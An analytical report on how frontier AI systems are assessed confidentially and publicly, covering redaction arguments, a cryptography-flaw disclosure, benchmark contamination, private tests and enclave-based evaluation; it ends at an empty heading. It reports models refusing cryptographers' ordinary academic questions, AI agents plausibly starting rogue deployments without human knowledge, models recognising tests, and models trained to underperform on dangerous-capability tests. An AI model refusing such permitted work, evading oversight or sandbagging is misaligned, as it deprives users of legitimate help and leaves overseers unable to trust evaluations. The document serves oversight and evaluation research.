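# Confidential and public assessment of frontier AI capabilities and risks

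## What is assessed, who assesses it and what can be kept secret

Outside experts assess what the most capable AI systems can do and how likely they are to cause serious harm. The companies that build these systems run their own assessments, but they have an obvious interest in the results, so governments, investors and the public also look to outside experts. These experts often need information that the companies will not publish, so readers may see their conclusions without the reasons for them.

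A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer (the company that builds it) has released it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying as others improve.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help somebody cause serious harm. The British government has an institute for this work, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods. Testers ask a model fixed sets of questions and have a second model grade the answers against expert-written marking schemes. They also give a model software tools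 and a long task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model in open-ended sessions. In human uplift studies, testers compare how people do on a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The automated tests take a few days, and a full investigation takes several weeks. AISI thought the science was too new for any of these methods to certify a system as safe. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

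In a risk report, a developer or an outsider argues from a model's scores, and from much else, to a likelihood of harm, because a high score alone does not establish how much danger the model poses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote a risk report in February 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then reviewed the report's section on the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development.

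METR was acting there as an assessor, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or judges its evidence about risk. Commercial firms also do this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Governments run tests themselves and also rely on others' results when they make policy. The public includes the users, insurers and investors who bear the consequences but can inspect very little. Developers have mostly treated outside assessment as a supplement to their own. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member firms first assess a model's capabilities and then their own safeguards, with outsiders supporting either stage "where appropriate".

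### Producing facts and judging them

Assessment covers two different jobs, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls fact generation and evidence analysis in a set of notes on the forum LessWrong. Fact generation includes running a capability evaluation and recording the score. An evidence analyst then judges what that score implies about risk, taking into account what the developer reports about its safeguards and its own use of the model.

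Shlegeris thinks that in the period of greatest danger, companies should report most of the relevant facts and outsiders should produce only a small share. If that happens, the analyst will rely largely on information compiled by the company under assessment. He also doubts that one organisation needs to both produce facts and write the overall judgement, because the skills differ. For example, he thinks specialists who try to break into a company's computers gain little from working alongside the people who write the judgement.

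He finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, combine the two jobs. Brundage and colleagues do so because they want auditors to look at a company as a whole. Harm can come from the way its models, hardware and management interact, so even a good test of one component may mislead about the whole. But they also accept that subcontractors or a consortium could supply expertise that a single auditor lacks, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

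An assessor who generates facts may want to keep the test secret, while one who analyses evidence may have to keep the company's disclosures secret. For example, an assessor might read a developer's internal records and publish a conclusion without the records. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as a criticism and expects to replace the term because it sounds like one. A more neutral term is "a conclusion from private evidence", meaning a published conclusion based on facts the reader does not see.

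His criterion is whether the conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. A published test score passes, even though readers cannot check it, because they need only believe the assessor is not lying. With a statement that "based on private facts, things look ok", readers must also believe that the assessor chose the right facts and reasoned well from them.

Readers may have to rely heavily on that second kind of trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish the highest-level conclusions it had reached about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, and readers cannot check. In *Evidence about risk should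 be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes this point about the whole field. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that people cannot develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement.

### Five separate choices

Most assessments are partly confidential and partly public. The parties decide separately whether to disclose the underlying evidence, the content of the tests, the findings, the terms of the assessment, and the fact that it took place.

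The underlying evidence includes internal models, company data and interviews with staff. An assessor can see all of it, while the public sees only part. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August 2026 report and other unpublished data. The content of a test usually belongs to the assessor or whoever wrote the questions, who may keep the questions private even from the developer.

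Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full assessment report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while giving everyone else a summary or a redacted version.

The terms of an assessment set who may see what, and who may cut or block the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and made no redactions. Without that notice, readers could not have known whether anything had been cut. Developers that grant private access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what assessors publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent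 reviews* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish its new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models either, Fortune (2026) reported in August, which left outsiders guessing at its thresholds and which models it covers.

Outsiders who do not know which models a government reviews cannot tell whether a particular review happened, or ask for its findings. If developers can keep unfavourable assessments secret, the ones that become public will be more favourable than average, and readers who take them as typical will think too highly of the industry.

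### Three assessments compared

The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, are near the public end of the range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), carries them out. NIST now also abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI on its website. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, of September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

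In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model is "open-weight", meaning that DeepSeek published the trained model itself, so the centre could run it on cloud computers without private access. CAISI published the scores, the test settings and the method for combining results. The method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The centre fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, which is still within the one-year threshold used by Brundage and colleagues.

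Readers can follow the calculation but cannot repeat all of it, because two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on V4 are not public. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on PortBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 scored 74% and Opus 79%. The tasks differ, so the wider gap on PortBench does not prove that DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public benchmark. But DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with models only about two months old, and the case for a longer lag rests partly on questions that readers cannot inspect. Shlegeris's notes, which classify a number of assessments, list CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as having no secrets on either side, but this overlooks the private benchmarks.

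The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies by analysing evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents on nine developers under 37 headings and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the headings as they saw fit. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute published the evidence and survey answers in full, so readers can examine the same material as the panel. It kept each reviewer's grades confidential and published only the averages, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

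Because the institute worked from public evidence, it could not verify what companies told it, and it admits that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It could not assess spending on the security of model files, since companies rarely reveal it. When a company discloses little, an assessor must either lower its score or guess at its practices. Shlegeris recalls that an earlier scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff thought the scorecard less credible for it. If the assessor guesses instead, a company whose practices are surprisingly bad gains by saying nothing.

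METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 combined both jobs. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Shlegeris thinks the report keeps little secret about the companies, only which company a given fact concerns. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites the report as an early use of AEF-1, a published standard for the terms of such work.

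| | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | AI Safety Index | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying evidence | Public: anyone can download the model | Public documents and published survey answers | Partly private |
| Test content | Two of nine benchmarks private | No tests of its own | Not secret, on Shlegeris's classification |
| Findings | Public | Average grades public, individual grades confidential | Public, some without the company's name |
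| Terms | No access agreement needed | Method and survey questions public | Published standard, AEF-1 |
| Fact that it took place | Public | Public | Public, with four companies named |

### From single models to whole companies

Assessors began with single models, mostly around the time of release. AISI built up its testing team from November 2023 and soon tested models before their public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, of January 2025, describes risks that this approach misses. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended goals while the company uses it internally. METR wanted developers to test earlier, monitor their internal use more closely and tell the public more about how they make decisions. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were proposing audits of entire companies, and METR's report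 that May covered internal models at four companies. In September, after a run of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, the heads of several developers called for embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to 12 September and the company's first four agreements to 16 November. Anthropic had by then started to give a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

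## Why companies and governments withhold evidence and findings

An assessor who works inside a developer sees much that readers never will. Developers and governments give four reasons for withholding this material. Publication could help attackers, teach rivals how to build a better model, speed up the race between developers, or make developers show assessors less. A developer may cite several of these reasons for the same redaction, but they rest on different premises and justify withholding different things.

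### Findings that could help attackers

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. The argument for withholding findings on this ground has three premises: readers could learn from some findings how to cause harm, or at least where to look; attackers could use those findings before defenders finish their repairs; and defenders can learn what they need without general publication. If all three are true, whoever makes such a finding should tell only the defenders until the repairs are complete.

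The argument for withholding findings is strongest when a model succeeds in a capability evaluation. A model that finds a security weakness has produced part of an attack, whereas testers have little to hide if it finds none. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography on which the internet relies to keep messages and payments private. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so users will have to move to different algorithms.

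The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings do not affect NIST's "post-quantum" standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to adopt these algorithms in several years but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

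The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to upgrade at once. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer.

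Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplied the best outside confirmation. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not say how the centre checked it. So the public got a second government's opinion of what was probably the same material. That opinion is still useful, because a mathematician who has read an attack can usually tell whether it works.

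Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government would disclose whether their cryptography findings weaken the assumptions behind the affected standards or break the standards completely. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one common standard was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do. The official statements were compatible with both accounts.

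Outsiders could not check the reassurance about the newer standards either. NIST expressed confidence in those standards on 3 December, but according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the statement appears to concern only research that Anthropic had already published.

Readers could at least see what the informed parties did. Anthropic and OpenAI took on an expensive upgrade years early, which they would be unlikely to do over a trivial finding. But the NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. It may have judged the danger differently, or thought that a whole country could not move as fast as two companies, but outsiders could not tell which.

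Anthropic handled its other cryptographic discovery more openly. On 16 November it gave several cryptographers its results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, and it published the results on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to which those cryptographers belong, estimated the danger in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

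The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time grows roughly as n^(p(k)·log n), where n is the size of each structured component in the cryptographic system, k is the number of components and p is a polynomial. The running time rises with n much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards fix n at 256 and gain strength by raising k, so this improvement does little against them. Attacking even their weakest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Any cryptographer can check or dispute that estimate, but outsiders have no such estimate for the undisclosed findings.

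The open route did not prevent a panic. Rumours spread before publication, and CIRG's new website, which promised a statement, added to them. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames impatient commentators and thinks people should have waited for the disclosure. Two weeks is a reasonable time to ask people to wait, but no end date has been announced for the secrecy over the other findings.

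The strongest objection to secrecy is that it can hurt defenders more than attackers. Thousands of organisations must replace their cryptography, and the companies cannot brief them all in private. Telling them to upgrade everything helps somewhat, but an organisation with few engineers needs to know which systems to fix first. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and notes that rushing can take important systems offline.

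Skilled readers were already working out what the officials had left unsaid. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred a likely target from the algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance. Nobody has confirmed his guess, but a hostile intelligence service can read the same guidance and has more mathematicians to analyse it than most of the organisations that need to upgrade.

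Whitehouse did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery and described the threat as one of national security. If that is right, the secrecy is aimed mainly at foreign states, which are also the attackers most likely to find the weaknesses on their own. The companies acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy therefore probably does little more than allow time for the upgrade. The methods are most worth hiding, because a rival who knows only that a weakness exists still has to find it.

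A government may also want to conceal a hazard because it could exploit it, and this makes it a poor choice to decide alone how long the hazard stays secret. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and was exploiting them. There is no public evidence that it was. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

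The argument can justify delaying publication, but it does not justify stopping the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, makes this distinction in her Fortune article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

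VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly for fear that China would steal it. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency has considered requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limiting what commercial AI users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

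Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but warns that such limits could be a catastrophe for public research in cryptography. Colleagues had already told Grubbs that the leading models were refusing their ordinary academic questions. If independent cryptographers lose access to these models, fewer people will be able to check future confidential findings.

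### Evidence that would help competitors

One argument for withholding evidence is that it would reveal trade secrets, because the evidence that helps an assessor can also help a competitor. For example, an assessor judging whether a model could automate AI research would benefit from knowing how much faster the developer's own staff work with the model, which tools they have built around it and where it still fails. A competitor would want the same information. People who make this argument say that competitors would use the evidence to catch up, and that the damage would outweigh the value of what the public learned. They conclude that the developer should show the evidence to assessors in confidence, if at all.

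Publication could do two kinds of damage. The developer might lose money, which is mostly a problem for its shareholders, or more developers might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which is a problem for everyone. Anthropic cited the second kind to justify its redactions to METR's study of the company's research speed, saying that publication could accelerate other developers. But outsiders can't easily separate the two, because the same redaction protects both the public and the company's lead.

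In 2023, the team that became METR published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude. The team had built agents, which are language models that use software tools to pursue a goal, but it left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built the agents. Readers could learn that an agent had failed a task but could not judge whether a better-built agent would have succeeded, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about future misuse. The same details might also have helped a developer make a small improvement to an agent's design.

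This argument excuses the most secrecy where evidence matters most. The facts that best show how close a company is to a dangerous capability are often the ones that would most help a competitor. The company also decides which facts count as secrets, and it can apply the label to something merely embarrassing. A reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether it hides a real secret.

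Developers could reduce the conflict by sharing results without the methods behind them. A company can state how much its research has sped up, with a range of uncertainty, without explaining how. In cryptography, CIRG has similarly asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A list of failed attacks would give defenders some grounds for confidence while giving competitors few usable methods. Even a bare result helps competitors by showing them that a line of work succeeds, but they would still have to do the work themselves.

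Commercial secrets also lose value over time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, so a secret about what a leading model can do may be worth little to competitors after a year. A training method might stay valuable for longer. A developer that redacts a score for commercial reasons could promise to release it on a fixed date, and would need a different justification for refusing to set one.

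### Scores that feed a race

Developers train their models towards well-known benchmarks, and investors treat public scores as a sign of who is ahead. According to the argument from racing, this attracts money and intensifies competition, so dangerous models arrive sooner and society has less time to prepare. Proponents of this argument conclude that evaluators should withhold impressive results.

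Evaluators can discourage training towards the test by keeping the questions private and publishing only the scores. Investment is harder to discourage, because the score itself attracts the money. Secrecy may not prevent a reaction either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared during the week of the cryptography warnings. No official had named an algorithm, so investors were staking large sums on guesses.

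Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had encouraged the founding of the team that became METR, argued in 2023 that sharing information about AI capabilities reduces risk on balance. He meant tests and their results, notes on what models do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results.

His main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer that underestimates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that its model cannot tell a test from the real world, and so trust a test that the model recognized. He thought governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

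He accepted that publication would also speed up AI development, but thought this downside was modest. The people pushing hardest for progress already work with the models every day, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm, but called this a wild guess.

A simple formula expresses part of his case. Suppose extra investment brings progress forward by one day now but slows it later, because it uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made then. Let r be the fraction of that day that society gets back through the later slowdown, and let v be the value of a later day relative to a day now. The net effect, in units of a day now, is rv − 1.

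For work on agents, Christiano put r at about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He thought v was at least 2, because researchers learn more about risk when they can study powerful systems, and governments pay more attention. If v is 2, the gain and loss cancel out at r = 0.5, society gains 0.8 of a day at r = 0.9, and it loses the whole day at r = 0. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured.

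Christiano noted that opponents had mostly not set out their case, but he recorded some replies. The first is that progress builds momentum, so a day gained now leads to more days gained later, which would make r negative. He thought the previous ten years were evidence against this. The second is that the useful policy research comes from a few committed people who would do it whether or not the dangers were visible, which would lower v. He answered that such research had grown in amount and quality as AI improved. He also admitted that it might look suspicious for every consideration to favour his side, and explained that he had backed the evaluation team because he already held these views.

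Developments since 2023 also weaken his argument. His figure for r assumed that developers were neglecting agents, and he expected r to be lower where investment was already heavy. Developers now invest heavily in agents, so less of each lost day is regained later. The powerful systems that he expected to make later days more valuable have also begun to arrive, so losing a day now does more harm than it did in 2023. He also considered agents an unusually safe way to build AI because people can follow their individual steps. METR's finding about possible rogue deployments inside four companies makes that harder to rely on.

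His argument about the benefits has held up better. In the cryptography case, the NSA changed its advice because of what the companies' models had found, which supports his claim that evidence of capability leads governments to act. But a private disclosure was enough for that. The public announcement, which contained no scores, was needed to persuade everyone else who has to upgrade. The case therefore supports telling governments promptly and warning the public more strongly than it supports publishing every detail.

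His argument is strongest for models already on sale, because competitors can test those themselves and learn little from a published score. It is weaker for unreleased models, because a score may be the first sign to competitors that a capability is possible.

### Evidence that only experts can read

The last argument for withholding raw evidence from inside a company, such as staff interviews or records of what a model did, is that people without training and context can easily misread it. Developers also show more to an assessor who will publish less. If an expert with fuller evidence judges better than an outsider with partial evidence, the public should prefer the expert's conclusion, even without seeing the evidence behind it. Some defenders of confidentiality add that experts speak more frankly in private, a claim that other fields have had longer to test.

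The objection to this arrangement is that the public gets a judgement it cannot check instead of evidence it could. That may be fair where experts have an agreed method. Two mathematicians who read the same attack on a cipher should agree on whether it works, so the public has reason to trust the NCSC's judgement of "valid". But as Cotra points out, experts have no agreed method for deciding whether a model might try to escape human control. The public most needs to see the reasoning behind that kind of judgement, but it sees very little of it under this arrangement.

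Confidential access can also keep experts out of public debate. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew about the hidden cryptographic findings had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke out. Academic cryptographers said little in public, and others speculated while the people best able to correct false rumours stayed quiet.

An example helps to show when fuller evidence is worth the confidentiality it requires. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An open assessment with thin evidence is right 75% of the time. A confidential assessment with full evidence is right 90% of the time, but in some cases pressure from the company makes the published verdict "safe" regardless of what the assessor found.

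Suppose that in 20% of cases company pressure makes the confidential assessor say "safe" regardless of the evidence. A model it calls "safe" then has a 23% chance of being dangerous, slightly lower than the 25% chance after a "safe" verdict from the open assessment. If this happens in 30% of cases, the chance rises to 28%, and the reader would do better with the thin, open assessment. The confidential assessor's "dangerous" verdicts are right 90% of the time in both cases, because company pressure never produces them.

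The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An alarming conclusion from private evidence is more credible than a reassuring one, unless the assessor had a reason to exaggerate the risk. Modest pressure on the assessor can also cancel out a large advantage in evidence. Confidential access therefore leaves the public better informed when the private files add a great deal and the assessor is free to publish bad news. If the company can block unwelcome conclusions, an assessment based on excellent access may be less useful to readers than a careful study of public documents.

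### A test for any redaction

When a company or government withholds a fact, readers can ask which argument for secrecy applies, how long that argument will remain valid, and who is meant not to learn the fact.

| Argument | What it covers | For how long | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Methods, and details that narrow an attacker's search | Until most users have left the affected systems | States or criminals able to carry out the attack |
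| Trade secrets | Training methods, internal tools, unreleased results | Until competitors reach the same point | Competing developers, but not regulators or assessors bound to secrecy |
| Racing | Test questions, and scores of unreleased models | Questions while the test is in use, scores until release | Developers and investors |
| Expert reading | Raw records and interviews | Until the assessor can publish them with an explanation | Untrained readers, but not a second expert |

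In the cryptography disclosure, the case for withholding the methods is strong because they would directly help an attacker. They may stay dangerous even after the upgrade if they can decrypt messages already recorded. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms holds for now, but it weakens with each good public guess and each month that defenders go without names they could have used.

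Withholding the exact dates of discovery is harder to justify, because knowing a date does not help anyone break a cipher. Competitors might use the dates to judge how fast a company's models are improving, but that concern is about racing or trade secrets and has little to do with protecting the internet. Publishing the dates would also let the public work out how long its systems stayed exposed while the companies and the government discussed what to disclose.

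## Testing a model when neither side reveals its secrets

Developers and assessors also keep secrets from each other. A developer keeps a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, secret because anyone who copies them can run the model. An assessor keeps the test questions secret because a developer that knows them can train the model to answer them. But running the test requires bringing the weights and the questions together.

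Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. It arises when the evaluator needs something the model's owner wants to hide, and the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide. The evaluator may need the weights, the training data or the model's design. The owner's need is less obvious. Owners want to know that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and although they don't need the questions themselves, the easiest way to find out is to watch what evaluators type.

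In practice, the assessor usually reveals its test questions to the developer. Most outside tests run over an API, which sends each question in plain text to the developer's computers. Some developers offer not to keep the text, but Bucknall and colleagues doubted that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

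### How leaked questions inflate scores

Benchmark contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with published questions, because developers train language models on much of the internet. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, took questions from practice material for American graduate and medical exams (Bansal and Maini, 2025, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*). Those questions could have been in a model's training data even before the benchmark existed.

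Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 25 of them, it will score about 25 + 0.6 × 75 = 70. A better model that can solve 65% but has seen none of the questions will score only about 65. In general, a model with ability a that has memorised a fraction m of the test scores a + m(1 − a). Memorisation therefore helps weaker models more. If m is 0.25, a model with an ability of 20% scores 40%, while one with an ability of 90% scores 92.5%.

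GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that the older problems had leaked, unless the newer ones were also much harder. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of 31 models, and later work in which larger models' scores were more inflated.

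If a model has memorised answers about dangerous biology, testers will overrate the danger, which at least errs on the side of caution. But if a developer has trained it to refuse the test's harmful requests, testers will overrate its safety. For example, a model that complies with 10% of harmful requests would appear to comply with 5% if its developer had trained it to refuse half of the test, even though it would still comply with 10% of new requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also train a model to do badly on known questions about dangerous abilities.

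### The price of private questions

Assessors can prevent most of this by never publishing the questions, but then readers cannot check whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right. They also have to trust whoever wrote the test, whose customers may include the companies being tested.

Bansal and Maini give the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on private tests. It ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while counting both companies among its customers. Such a company has a reason to write tests that favor its clients. Even if it tries to be fair, the experts who write training answers for one model may later grade several models, and they will tend to prefer answers that resemble their own.

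Bansal and Maini simulated that innocent form of bias, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for the experts at two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' answers to 805 new queries. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 51% of the time.

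The two judges therefore differed by about 12 percentage points on the same answers. This gap doesn't show how biased each judge was, because the copy trained on Claude's answers may actually have been better. Human experts might also be more or less biased than language models. Bansal and Maini did not observe the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings, so their experiment supports disclosing business ties but is not evidence of wrongdoing.

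Hidden questions do not stop a developer from choosing which results to publish, either. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users write their own questions and vote between two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a company that privately tested 27 variants there before releasing one. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. An assessor can correct for this only by recording every attempt.

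Keeping the test secret from the developer also deprives the assessor of the developer's help. After the team that became METR tested an Anthropic model, the company wrote that it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell developers more about the test, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

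Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring rules private while making its design public. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does measure it. Their proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its publisher keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that vendors never see, and in 2026 it announced a similar programme for AI models.

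Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the SAT comparison is limited, because a student forgets most of the questions, whereas a developer's computers can log every question that arrives over an API. AI tests therefore need stricter secrecy than exams for people. The proposal also keeps the answer key hidden, so errors in it could go unnoticed for years. Assessors could reduce that problem by publishing retired questions.

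Bucknall and colleagues would sometimes hide the methods and metrics too. They cite Volkswagen, which knew the official American emissions test in enough detail to write software that recognised its conditions, such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the cars' emission controls properly only when it detected those conditions. The two proposals conflict less if assessors disclose a test's purpose but not its exact settings. A developer gains little by learning that a test measures skill at finding software flaws, but it could use the precise format of the tasks to train a model to recognise them.

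### Hashed answers and secure hardware

Some test material, such as correct answers to questions about biological weapons, is too dangerous to publish. A 2023 proposal called hashmarks would let people test models on such topics without circulating the answers. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Websites use hash functions to store passwords.

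Experts write questions with short answers and hash the answers. An organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions, collects their hashed answers and keeps only the questions on which enough of them agree. The organiser can check the agreement without reading any answer. Anyone can then download the questions and hashed answers, hash a model's reply to a question and see whether the two hashes match.

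The method works only for answers with one exact wording, since changing a single letter changes the whole hash. Attackers can also guess answers, so the proposal slows them down with a hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. Trying 10,000 candidate answers would take a week on one core but only ten minutes on a thousand. A good language model could shorten the search by ranking the candidates. Hashmarks also do little against contamination, because the questions are public and a developer could pay an expert to answer them. The developer also runs the test itself, so everyone else must trust it to report the true score.

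In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a puzzle about two millionaires who want to learn which is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers have since found ways to compute any function on secret inputs, but the extra computation and communication can be prohibitive, according to *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*. The post explores a less demanding alternative, in which a language model that both sides trust acts as the go-between inside a secure computer.

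Most recent work uses enclaves instead. An enclave is a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Each side compares this signed hash, called an attestation, with the software it agreed to. If they match, the developer uploads the weights and the assessor uploads the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

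Both sides may want to hide their code as well as their data, since the code could show how the developer runs its model or how the assessor grades. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Both sides must still trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its keys and not to conspire with the company that owns the computer. They must also trust the manufacturer's lowest-level software, which they cannot inspect, and hope the rest has no exploitable flaw. Speed is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5% of computing power, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes changes that remove most of the slowdown on newer chips.

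### The "double-blind" test of August 2026

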